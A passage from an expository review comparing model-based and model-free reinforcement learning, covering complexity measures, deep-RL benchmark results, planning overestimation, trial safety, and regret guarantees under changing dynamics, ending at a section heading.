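To compare the approaches beyond this one family, theorists measure how many different policies a learner must try to expose every wrong candidate. For value functions, the measure is the Bellman rank, which is the rank of a table with a row for each policy that could collect data and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the average amount by which the candidate violates the Bellman equation in the states the policy reaches. The rank is the fewest rows needed to calculate all the others. If it is small, a few well-chosen policies are enough to expose every wrong candidate.

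The witness rank is the counterpart for models. It uses the mismatch $\mathcal{W}$ between a model's predictions and what happens, as well as the Bellman error $\mathcal{E}$ of the value function that the model implies. Sun and colleagues define it as the smallest rank of any table $A$ that satisfies, for every pair of candidate models $M$ and $M'$,

$$\kappa\,\mathcal{E}(M,M') \le A(M,M') \le \mathcal{W}(M,M'), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

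Sources disagree about how the two ranks relate. Sun and colleagues assume that $\mathcal{W}$ is at least as large as $\mathcal{E}$, so the table of Bellman errors itself satisfies the condition, and the smallest qualifying rank cannot exceed the Bellman rank. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, likewise report that their model-based measure is always smaller than the Bellman rank. However, Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls the two ranks incomparable.

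Even with a smaller rank, the model-based learner may not need less data overall, because the bounds also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There can be far more candidate models than value functions, since many different models imply the same values. For this reason, Sun and colleagues call the two data requirements incomparable in general, which may explain Steier's wording. A model has the clear advantage when describing the environment is not much harder than describing the value of acting well in it.

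### Problems with no known structure

If designers know nothing about the structure, the learner has to fill in a table entry by entry, and a model saves little data. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Steier gives the number of episodes that the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case as roughly

$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps worth up to a point each, coming within one point of the best policy takes around 10 million episodes, leaving aside constants and logarithms. Problems in which the best action is clearly better than the others can need far fewer.

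Model-based algorithms achieve this rate even though a transition table has $S^2A$ entries, because they can find a good policy without estimating every entry accurately. When Tu and Recht reviewed the field in 2019, the best model-free bound on lost reward was larger than the model-based bound by a factor of only $\sqrt{H}$, or about 3 for a ten-step episode. In 2020 Zihan Zhang, Yuan Zhou and Xiangyang Ji published a model-free algorithm whose bound doesn't have this extra factor, ignoring logarithmic terms, once there is enough data.

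These results are consistent with one another if the saving comes from prior knowledge built into the learner. For the regulator, this knowledge is that the dynamics are linear, and for the factored problems, it is which components interact. The braking car in the rain needed only one measurement because its designers had given it a formula with a single unknown. A model-based learner with an unstructured table has no such prior knowledge.

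### Current deep learning benchmarks

Deep networks have to discover structure themselves by learning a representation, an internal description of the state that makes later predictions easier. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) proved that a model-based and a model-free learner reach identical answers if both use the same representation and estimate everything linearly from it. They suggest that the main benefit of learning a model may therefore be the representation that comes with it.

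They test this idea with an agent called MR.Q. During training, one of its networks learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end. The agent uses these predictions only to shape its representation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MR.Q, unlike DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, does not generate predicted trajectories or plan. It learns values from real transitions and acts directly from its policy, so Fujimoto and colleagues class it as model-free.

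They compared it with other agents on 118 simulated tasks. In the table, a score of 1 matches TD3, an older model-free algorithm, on the Gym tasks and human performance on Atari. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance and move, has a maximum score of 1,000.

| Benchmark | Training steps | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion, 5 tasks | 1 million | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
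| DeepMind Control from body sensors, 28 tasks | 500,000 | 835 | 783 | 530 | 254 |
| DeepMind Control from images, 28 tasks | 500,000 | 602 | 492 | 463 | 110 |
| Atari, 57 games | 2.5 million | 2.54 | not tested | 3.74 | −0.09 |

The model-free agent MR.Q beat both model-based agents in continuous control, while DreamerV3 did best on Atari with a model that has 40 times as many parameters. The largest gap in the first three rows is between two model-free methods, MR.Q and PPO. The claim that model-free learning needs a lot of data may be based on PPO, which engineers favour for training in fast simulators but which makes poor use of each step.

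To measure how much the representation contributes, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a version of MR.Q without the prediction tasks. Its score fell by 0.56 on Gym, and on DeepMind Control it fell by about 190 points with body sensors as input and about 70 with images. The first two drops are larger than MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2, so without the prediction tasks it would have scored below TD-MPC2 on those benchmarks, though it would still have led narrowly on images. Predicting one step ahead instead of five made little difference in continuous control, which suggests that the agent does not need long predictions to learn a useful representation.

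### When planning helps

The representation may explain much of the benefit, and adding planning can reduce performance. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) gave MR.Q the planner from TD-MPC2. MR.Q's performance fell on 16 of the 17 tasks they examined closely, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's.

Chang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the planner and the value function. The planner chooses the actions the agent takes, but the value function learns about the actions the policy would have chosen. The agent rarely tries those actions, so the value function's estimates of them go uncorrected and drift upwards. Improving the model, the usual remedy, would not help. Their agent, MRS.Q, learns ten value functions and always uses the lowest estimate.

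The next table shows scores after a million steps. Chang and colleagues divide the DeepMind Control and HumanoidBench scores by 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, and the tasks are harder when the robot has hands. BMPC and TD-M(PC)² are successors to TD-MPC2, and SimbaV2 is a strong model-free agent.

| Agent | Plans when acting | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
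|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q with a planner | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On the humanoid with hands, MRS.Q scored almost twice as high as MR.Q, and even the naive planner helped. On DeepMind Control, MRS.Q did slightly worse than MR.Q. Planning seems to help most with the bodies that are hardest to control and to add little with easier ones. Some of the gain may come from the ten value functions rather than from planning, since the main comparison does not include an agent that has them but does not plan.

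The exact scores may be unreliable. TD-MPC2 scored 1.04 on the five Gym tasks in Fujimoto and colleagues' tests but 0.41 in Chang and colleagues' tests, even though Scott Fujimoto worked on both papers and both report the same score for MR.Q. That difference is larger than most of the differences between algorithms.

The most sample-efficient method has continued to change. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, improved BMPC by averaging the predictions of four dynamics models and averaging over plans of different lengths. Their agent matched BMPC's final performance on HumanoidBench and DeepMind Control with 57 per cent fewer steps, so it would need about 430,000 steps where BMPC needs a million. They report the best sample efficiency so far on both benchmarks, though their comparison lacks several humanoid tasks for one model-free rival, DR.Q, and uses an easier robot,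 without hands, for another. DR.Q, introduced in *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026), refines how MR.Q learns a representation and beats MR.Q on every benchmark in that paper.

Model-based agents also differ in how much data and computing they need. *VIGOR* (2026) found TD-MPC2 more sample-efficient than the Dreamer family on six DeepMind Control tasks, and attributed part of Dreamer's higher computing needs in training to reconstructing its observations.

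Learning to predict the environment still saves data compared with learning from rewards alone, but an agent can get much of that saving without planning or training on predicted trajectories. Planning may save more, depending on the task and on how well the agent controls its overestimates. Data savings are therefore a weaker reason to choose planning in a changing environment, but a planner can still use a corrected model immediately. MR.Q has a short-range predictor, but it still has to relearn its values and policy when conditions change.

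### Real trials and harmful trials

These benchmarks count all simulated steps equally. A step on a real machine is far more expensive than a simulated one, and a step that injures someone is worse still.

The racing drone Swift needed 120 million simulated steps, which is poor sample efficiency by the standards of the tables above, but only about 50 seconds of real flight. A model-based agent that learned entirely on the real drone would have had to be extremely efficient to need less flight time. Sample efficiency matters most when engineers can't build a good simulator or when conditions have changed since the simulator was built.

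An agent that needs fewer real trials to learn a task can still have more harmful ones. Suppose a model-based agent learns a task in 300,000 steps and fails once every 100 steps, while a model-free agent takes 3 million steps but fails once every 10,000. The model-based agent fails 3,000 times and the model-free agent 300 times. The benchmark scores above do not include these failures, because they measure average reward during evaluation and leave out anything that happens in training, such as a fall.

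Methods that use data efficiently can be dangerous because of how they collect it. In Tu and Recht's control problem, the plug-in learner gathers data by applying random inputs with no feedback, which is safe only if the machine is stable on its own. A hovering drone would crash. Sun and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly selects the candidate model that predicts the highest reward and tries the best policy under that model. It learns quickly because failed attempts let it discard wrong models.

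Theoretical guarantees do not remove this danger either. Steier's survey covers guarantees that an agent will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a certain number of episodes, but these do not limit the harm done during those episodes. Steier notes that a clinical trial cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges. Some algorithms for finite problems also issue a certificate before each episode that bounds how far the current policy may fall short of the best one. An operator could wait for a low enough bound before deployment, but the bound applies to total reward, so it limits harm only to the extent that the reward accounts for harm.

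Some evidence suggests that a cautious agent can also learn efficiently. Evers and colleagues tested a penalty that steers the policy away from actions whose value the agent is unsure of. It helped only on tasks that can end early, for example because a robot falls. Chang and colleagues likewise found that taking the lowest of ten value estimates was more useful on such tasks. High-stakes tasks are similar because a failure often cannot be undone, so an agent that overestimates a risky action loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. However, neither group counted failures during training. The comparison by Eisele and colleagues, in which a model and a learned filter reduced failures at least a hundredfold, is more direct evidence, but much of the reduction may be due to the filter.

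Designers can avoid new trials by training on existing records, such as a hospital's treatment history. The amount of data they need then depends on how well the records cover the situations the new policy would create. If no patient in the records received a certain dose, more records like these will not show what that dose does. Steier's survey expresses this as a coverage factor that multiplies the required data. If the factor is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement without further assumptions. This affects both approaches, although a model with the right structure might supply the missing assumption, for example that the response to a drug changes smoothly with the dose.

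### Training time and time per decision

Computing power for training is usually the easiest requirement to meet, because a company can rent more machines but cannot undo an accident. The amount needed still varies widely. Evers and colleagues' agent takes 47 minutes to train for 100,000 decision steps on one A100, a data-centre processor. Swift's first 100 million steps took 50 minutes on a workstation, almost a thousand times as many per minute. The tasks and hardware differ, but the comparison shows why engineers with a fast simulator often accept a method that wastes data.

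Planning during training requires more computing. Chang and colleagues note that using a planner to calculate every training target would require 256 searches per update, one for each example in the batch. They therefore train the value function with the policy's actions and accept the mismatch between policy and planner, which causes overestimation. Evers and colleagues found that most of their training time went on planning again from old states to refresh the policy's targets. They cut that planning to an eighth with little loss of performance, which saved enough computing to offset the three extra dynamics models.

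Training time can also affect safety. If an agent has to retrain after conditions change, an eight-hour training run means the system is out of service or at higher risk for that time.

The cost of each decision is a separate matter, because it falls on the computer inside the machine. MR.Q makes a decision by running its encoder and policy once. DreamerV3 also acts without planning, so it is expensive to train but does not have to search before each action. BMPC considers 512 sequences of three actions and refines them six times, which requires about

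$$512 \times 3 \times 6 \approx 9{,}200$$

one-step predictions for each decision. Evers and colleagues plan six steps ahead with four models, which raises the number to about 74,000. A graphics processor can evaluate the sequences side by side, but each step of a sequence has to wait for the one before, and each refinement has to wait for the previous results. Even with unlimited parallel hardware, their planner needs 36 rounds of prediction in a row before the machine can act.

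Looking further ahead makes the search harder, even with a perfect model. Chang and colleagues describe a chain in which only one of ten actions at each step leads to a reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63 per cent chance of finding a successful one when looking three steps ahead, but only about one chance in ten million when looking ten steps ahead. Practical planners use a learned policy to suggest good sequences, which helps but makes them depend on that policy.

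At 20 m/s, a planner that takes 50 milliseconds adds a metre to the braking car's stopping distance. That delay may be worthwhile if the planner detects the wet road and brakes 25 metres earlier. A small racing drone cannot carry a data-centre processor and may need 500 commands a second, which leaves two milliseconds for each. Its designers would probably have to do the planning during training and install a policy that imitates the result. The drone could then respond in time, but it could no longer check a new situation before acting.

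## How the speed of change limits each approach

Even an agent that picks its actions in milliseconds can adapt too late if it learns too slowly. It has to collect data in the new conditions, and if they change again before it has enough, it never catches up. Theorists have worked out how much reward an agent can lose as change gets faster. Some cite such results as a reason to avoid dynamics models in a changing environment, though later work has weakened that argument.

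### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, study an agent that works in $M$ episodes of $H$ steps, or $T = MH$ steps in total. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point. Rewards and transition probabilities can both change from one episode to the next, and the variation budget $\Delta$ measures the total change:

$$\Delta = \sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[\max_{s,a}\big|r_h^{m+1}(s,a)-r_h^{m}(s,a)\big| + \max_{s,a}\big\lVert P_h^{m+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_h^{m}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1\Big]$$

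The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next states, which is at most 2. Suppose braking in some state always leads to one next state on a dry road and always to a different one in the rain. The arrival of rain then adds 2 per step, or 20 for a ten-step episode. Because the formula takes the maximum over states, ice on a single bridge adds as much as ice on every road. A pattern that repeats in every episode adds nothing, because the formula compares each step only with the same step of the next episode.

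Dynamic regret is the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for each episode:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[V_1^{m,\star}(s_1^m) - V_1^{m,\pi}(s_1^m)\Big]$$

Here $V_1^{m,\star}$ is the value of the best policy for the conditions of episode $m$, and $V_1^{m,\pi}$ is the value of the agent's own policy. The older measure, static regret, compares the agent with the single policy that does best over the whole run. If the penalty for collisions is high enough, that policy brakes early every day in case of rain. A car that followed it would have no static regret, but it would have dynamic regret because it would lose time on dry days.

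### Restarts and sliding windows

An algorithm designed for a fixed environment can keep losing reward at a steady rate in a changing one, because outdated data still influences its choices. Designers usually either restart the agent at intervals, so that it discards what it has learned, or give it a sliding window, so that it learns only from its most recent data.

Neither remedy requires a dynamics model. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2023) applies a sliding window to a model-free agent. The agent keeps every candidate value function that fits the recent data, with some allowance for change within the window, and acts on the one that predicts the most reward.

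Mao and colleagues' model-free algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is a form of Q-learning that uses restarts. At each restart, it sets every action value to the most reward the agent could still collect in the episode. The agent always takes the action with the highest value, and values fall as data comes in, so it keeps trying an action until it has evidence that another is better.

Frequent restarts waste time on relearning, while rare ones leave the agent with stale values. Ignoring the size of the problem, $D$ equal periods of learning cost about $\sqrt{T/D}$ each, or $\sqrt{DT}$ in total, and stale values cost about $\Delta T/D$. These two costs are equal when

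$$D = \Delta^{2/3}T^{1/3}$$

and the total loss is then proportional to $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. If the environment changes eight times as fast, the agent should restart four times as often, and it can expect to lose about twice as much.

For $S$ states and $A$ actions, and a large enough $T$, Mao and colleagues prove that the dynamic regret of RestartQ-UCB is at most

$$\tilde O\big(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H\,T^{2/3}\big)$$

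where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. They also prove that for any algorithm, with or without a model, there is an environment in which it loses at least

$$\Omega\big(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}\big)$$

Dividing the upper bound by $T$ gives an average loss per step of $H(SA\Delta/T)^{1/3}$. The table applies both bounds to a problem with $SA = 100$ and $H = 10$. The times assume that the system makes ten decisions a second and that each change in the weather adds 20 units of variation.

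| Variation per step, $\Delta/T$ | Time between weather changes | Steps between restarts | Upper bound on loss per step | Lower bound on loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 6 years | 4.6 million | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 in a million | 23 days | 215,000 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 days | 46,000 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 10,000 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

If the weather changes every 23 days of non-stop driving, the agent could still lose almost half of the available reward under the guarantee. If it changes every 5.6 hours, the guarantee is uninformative, because no agent can lose more than the one point that each step offers. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the loss grows with the speed of change, not how much a real car would lose. The last row still makes sense because the agent has to learn about 1,000 combinations of state,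 action and step, and with 10,000 steps between restarts it sees each ten times on average.

The average loss depends on the rate of change, $\Delta/T$, so a longer run doesn't reduce it if the environment keeps changing at the same rate. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) points out that when gradual change never slows down, even the best achievable regret grows in proportion to time. Brake pads wearing at a steady rate are one example. Guarantees that the average loss will shrink to zero apply only to environments that settle down or change less and less often.

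Mao and colleagues derive the lower bound from an extreme case, in which the dynamics change between segments of the run so that nothing the agent learned in one segment is useful in the next. Rain changes only one number in the braking car's formula, so a learner that starts with that formula can do much better than the bound.

### What restarts cost in practice

Mao and colleagues tested RestartQ-UCB on a simulated combination lock, a task designed to be hard to explore. When the environment changed abruptly, their algorithm earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts.

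Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found two weaknesses in this design. The agent forgets everything at each restart, and it restarts on a fixed schedule even if nothing has changed. One of their remedies raises each stored value by the most that the true value could have changed, instead of resetting it to the maximum. Another tracks recent reward and restarts the agent when relearning seems likely to gain more reward than it loses. Their remedies cut dynamic regret by up to 91 per cent on the combination lock and 74 per cent in randomly generated environments. Some versions require the variation budget, which operators rarely know.

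Restarts are hazardous for a machine that can hurt someone. After each restart, RestartQ-UCB resets its value estimates for all actions, including driving towards an obstacle, to the maximum, and it lowers an estimate only after trying the action. Restarts triggered by falling reward happen less often, but only after the agent has performed badly for some time. Both kinds of restart require a separate safeguard to keep the machine safe while it relearns.

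### The perils of drift

A model-based agent with a sliding window can run into a different problem if its window covers several periods with different dynamics. The agent then averages the periods into a model that matches none of them. In the worst case, a state that the agent can always reach in one step looks almost unreachable in that model. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) call this problem the perils of drift in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*.

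Their example amounts to a machine with two positions and two buttons. At any time, one button moves the machine to its other position and the other does nothing, but from time to time the buttons swap functions. The window covers 4,000 steps, in four periods of 1,000:

1. The machine is in position A, and the agent keeps pressing button 1, which does nothing.
2. The buttons swap, so the next press of button 1 moves the machine to position B. There the agent's policy is to press button 2, which now does nothing.
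3. The buttons swap back just as the agent switches to a policy of pressing button 1 in position B, which again does nothing.
4. The buttons swap once more, and the next press of button 1 returns the machine to position A. There the new policy is to press button 2, which does nothing.

In each position, the agent has now made 1,001 presses of button 1, one of which moved the machine, and 999 presses of button 2, none of which did. Its model therefore predicts that changing position takes about 1,000 presses, although a single press of the correct button would have been enough at any moment.

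Algorithms of this type allow a margin of error around their estimates and plan optimistically, using the most favourable dynamics within it, but this does not solve the problem. The margin shrinks as data accumulates, and Cheung and colleagues prove that even under the most favourable model within it, reaching the other position takes at least about $\sqrt{W/\log W}$ steps, where $W$ is the length of the window. More data from the same mixture of periods therefore makes the other position look farther away.

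Their remedy is to widen the margin by a fixed amount $\eta$. The agent considers any transition probabilities $p$ that satisfy

$$\lVert p(\cdot\mid s,a) - \hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1 \le \text{margin}(s,a) + \eta$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate from the window. With $\eta = 0.1$, the agent can assume at least a 5 per cent chance that a button works, so it expects to need about 20 presses at most and considers the journey worth trying. If the true dynamics still lie outside the widened range, the environment must have changed by a substantial amount, and the variation budget limits how often that can happen. The resulting dynamic regret is at most

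$$\tilde O\big(D_{\max}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}(\Delta+1)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}\big)$$

where $D_{\max}$, the largest diameter, is the expected number of steps for the hardest journey between two states under the best policy. When $\Delta/T$ is one in a million, the loss per step is proportional to $(\Delta/T)^{1/4} \approx 0.03$, compared with $(\Delta/T)^{1/3} = 0.01$ for RestartQ-UCB, before either figure takes the size of the problem into account.

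This analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover unrecoverable crashes. Optimistic planning is also wrong for a car approaching an obstacle, because it assumes the best grip that the data allows.

The buttons are a worst case as well. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), a longer version of the work, shows that the widening is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, there is one action that always has at least a fixed chance of leading directly from the first to the second. Some inventory problems meet this condition, but the buttons don't because neither always works. Rain weakens a car's brakes but does not swap them with the accelerator, so the car's software is less likely to estimate that the car cannot stop. Averaging wet and dry data would still give the wrong stopping distance.

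### A method that works with either kind of learner

Mao and colleagues cite the perils of drift as one reason to prefer model-free learning. However, Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, showed that model-based algorithms can avoid the problem with a smaller penalty. Their method, MASTER, is a black-box reduction that adapts an algorithm for fixed environments to changing ones, using only the algorithm's outputs and guarantees. They applied it to Q-learning and to UCRL, a model-based algorithm.

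MASTER schedules several copies of the base algorithm for periods of different lengths. At any time, only the scheduled copy with the shortest period acts. Each copy produces an optimistic estimate of the reward that the best policy can earn. If actual rewards fall well short of these estimates, conditions have probably got worse, and MASTER restarts everything. It also restarts if a copy earns much more than an earlier estimate, because something better must have become available. An agent running since the beginning would probably miss such an improvement, since it rarely retries actions that once did badly.

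When the road dries, a car that has learned to brake early in the rain can't tell from its rewards that it could now brake later, because braking early still works. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studied how much reward an agent gives up to check for such improvements in bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. With less noise, the agent needs fewer trials to evaluate each option, but it still has to keep checking options that may have improved while it wasn't using them.

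For the model-based version, Wei and Luo replace the fixed widening with an adaptive one. It starts small and doubles when necessary, and the agent restarts if the total becomes too large. The table compares the leading terms of the guarantees, where $L$ is the number of periods between abrupt changes.

| Algorithm | Type | Growth of dynamic regret | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
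| RestartQ-UCB | model-free | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | total change |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB, a variant by Mao and colleagues | model-free | $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + T^{3/4}$ | nothing about the change |
| Sliding window with fixed widening | model-based | $\Delta^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | total change, or nothing in a variant |
| MASTER with Q-learning | model-free | smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | nothing about the change |
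| MASTER with UCRL | model-based | smaller of $\sqrt{LT}$ and $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | largest diameter |

With adaptive widening, the model-based algorithm has the same rate as the model-free ones, so its slower rate in earlier work came from the fixed widening, not from using a model. If the largest diameter and the amount of change are both unknown, the model-based version has an extra $T^{3/4}$ term, as Double-Restart Q-UCB does.

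Algorithms that restart on a fixed schedule or use a fixed-length window can guarantee regret of about $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, compared with $\sqrt{LT}$ for an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change. For ten periods in a billion steps, that is about 2.2 million points compared with 100,000.

MASTER achieves this only in extremely long runs, as Gerogiannis and colleagues discovered when they put the constants back. Even with the most favourable settings, its more demanding test requires two average rewards to differ by at least

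$$\frac{54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}}$$

MASTER's two tests detect a change only when two average rewards differ by more than a threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the averages can never differ by more than 1, but in a run of a million rounds the threshold is about 15.6. It drops to 1 only at about 1.24 billion rounds, which takes almost four years at ten rounds a second. In shorter runs, neither test can detect anything. MASTER's guarantee is uninformative up to $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds, or more than a million years at the same rate.

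Gerogiannis and colleagues also simulated bandits that change abruptly, and methods that use standard statistical tests for change consistently outperformed MASTER. An engineer who needs to detect a change would do better to use one of those tests, even though MASTER has the more general theorem.

### Drift and uncertainty in continuous systems

These theorems apply mostly to tables of states and actions, while real machines have continuous positions and speeds. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, give what they believe is the first dynamic regret guarantee for continuous, nonlinear systems in general. Their agent learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for each state and action $z$. If $f_n$ is the true dynamics in episode $n$ and the agent has kept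 its data since episode $m$, then with high probability the error in each state variable satisfies

$$\big|f_n(z)-\mu(z)\big| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) + \xi\sum_{s=m}^{n-1}\lVert f_{s+1}-f_s\rVert$$

The term $\beta\sigma(z)$ is the usual margin of error, which shrinks as the agent collects data. The remaining term is the drift since episode $m$, multiplied by a factor $\xi$ that grows with the amount of data kept. The Gaussian process assumes that all its data comes from the same dynamics, so $\sigma$ does not include this drift.

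Suppose the braking car has measured its deceleration 1,000 times on dry roads, at 8 metres per second squared, and then ten times in the rain, at 4. Each measurement has a typical error of 0.5. The average of all the data is 7.96, and its standard error of about 0.02 suggests high precision, but it is about twice the true value in the rain. If the car used only the last ten measurements, its estimate would be 4, which is much more accurate despite a larger standard error of about 0.16.

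Drift weakens an important safety argument for model-based learning because it makes the planner's margin of error too narrow. Iten and colleagues show that drift has the same effect on their bound for predicted reward under every policy. A planner can avoid regions where model uncertainty is high, but it cannot reduce this part of the bound by choosing different actions. It has to discard old data or add an explicit allowance for drift. Designers need some idea of how fast the system can change to set that allowance.

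### How much data to keep

Iten and colleagues propose two algorithms. R-OMBRL empties its data buffer at regular intervals, and SW-OMBRL keeps a sliding window of recent episodes. If $p$ is the reset interval or the length of the window, the dynamic regret over $N$ episodes is at most

$$\tilde O\Big(N\sqrt{\Gamma_p^3/p} + \Gamma_p\,p^{3/2}P_N\Big)$$

where $P_N$ is the variation budget for the dynamics and $\Gamma_p$ measures how hard they are to learn from $p$ episodes. The first term is the cost of having too little data and falls as $p$ grows. The second is the cost of stale data and rises with $p$. If $\Gamma_p$ changes slowly enough to ignore, the two are equal when

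$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{p}} = p^{3/2}P_N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \sqrt{\frac{N}{P_N}}$$

The best window is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the drift per episode. Leaving out constants, a drift of 0.0001 per episode gives a window of 100 episodes, and four times as much drift gives a window of 50. The window shrinks more slowly than the drift grows because a very short window leaves too little data to fit a model. If the agent keeps all its data, so that $p = N$, and the total drift is not tiny, the stale-data term in the bound grows faster than the number of episodes, which makes the guarantee worthless.

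### Weakening motors and a model car

To test their algorithms, Iten and colleagues gradually weakened the motors of simulated machines. In episode $n$, the strongest command that a machine could carry out was

$$\bar u_n = e^{-an}(u_{\max}-u_{\min}) + u_{\min}$$

where $a$ sets the speed of the decay. At the fastest rate they used for a simulated running robot and a hopping one, $a = 0.007$, about half of the removable strength was gone after 100 episodes. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks, because Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data. They compared both algorithms with SOMBRL, a similar model-based agent that keeps all its data.

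At all three rates of decay, SOMBRL failed to keep up with the change and its regret rose quickly, while the algorithms that dropped old data had much lower regret. In a wider set of simulated machines, all three algorithms performed about equally well until the motors began to weaken, and then SOMBRL performed worse than the other two.

The researchers also tested R-OMBRL on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn around and park. At full power, sliding the car into place worked best, but from the 14th episode they gradually reduced the maximum throttle until only ordinary parking was possible. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL could park the car, while SOMBRL, which still had data from the high-power episodes, could not.

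These results are good evidence that a model-based agent has to forget, but they do not show how it would cope with an unexpected change. Iten and colleagues tuned the windows separately for each machine, from 20 episodes for a pendulum to 1,200 for a walking robot, and an operator cannot tune a window for a change they do not foresee. The agents also periodically mix new random values into their networks. The strength of this mixing strongly affected performance, so the shorter memory may not explain all of the improvement.

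Iten and colleagues tested only gradual changes in one direction, leaving abrupt and cyclic changes to future work. They did not test a purely model-free agent. Reduced throttle makes a car slower and probably safer, but reduced grip makes it more dangerous.

### Ranking algorithms and ranking approaches

Both kinds of learner have to limit the influence of old data, but one may still do better than the other under the same rate of change. Mao and colleagues compare their model-free algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, with a model-based algorithm by Domingues and colleagues whose regret bound has the same powers of $\Delta$ and $T$. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps per episode, the model-based bound is about 15 times as large. But a regret bound is only what has been proved about an algorithm. Model-based algorithms already achieve the best possible rate in fixed environments, so a better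 proof or a modified algorithm might close the gap.

Mao and colleagues also report that RestartQ-UCB earned about the same reward as LSVI-UCB-Restart with 0.18 per cent of the computing time. Their table lists both algorithms as model-free, so the saving can't be credited to doing without a model. They attribute most of the difference to the large number of features they gave LSVI-UCB-Restart, which had to solve a fitting problem with those features at every step.

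Mao and colleagues' argument about other agents is more relevant to traffic, where a car's environment changes partly because other drivers adapt. The argument is that model-based methods are ruled out because they would need the other drivers' actions to estimate the dynamics, and the car cannot observe those actions. That is true of a model that predicts how everyone's actions combine. But a car could instead count how often each outcome follows its own actions and treat other drivers as part of a changing environment, which is how RestartQ-UCB treats them. Both this kind of model and a table of action values would go out of date as the drivers adapted.

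The theorems also assume that the agent has almost no advance information about how its environment will change, but designers usually have some. If they give the agent a reliable measurement of grip, wet and dry roads become different states of one fixed environment, and rain no longer adds to the variation budget. Rapid motor adaptation has much the same effect for a model-free policy, and the braking car's formula has it for a model-based agent. For changes that designers can foresee, this preparation probably matters more than the difference between the published rates.

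If a change goes beyond what the designers prepared for, model-based and model-free agents both have to relearn. Dynamic regret is a poor guide to the danger during this period because it adds up lost reward over the whole run, so many slightly slow journeys can count the same as one collision in the first hour of rain. Designers therefore need to estimate how long relearning would take and keep the machine safe in the meantime, for example with a lower speed limit or a more cautious safety filter.

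## Which past experience to keep after a change

How quickly an agent relearns after a change depends partly on which old data it keeps. Sliding windows and restarts discard data by age alone, and under their regret bounds, the best memory length gets shorter as the environment changes more. This works if each change is permanent, but if the old conditions return, as when a wet road dries, the agent has thrown away data it needs. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) measures how much this matters and tests whether a robot's own movements reveal when to discard old data.

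### Stale data and scarce data

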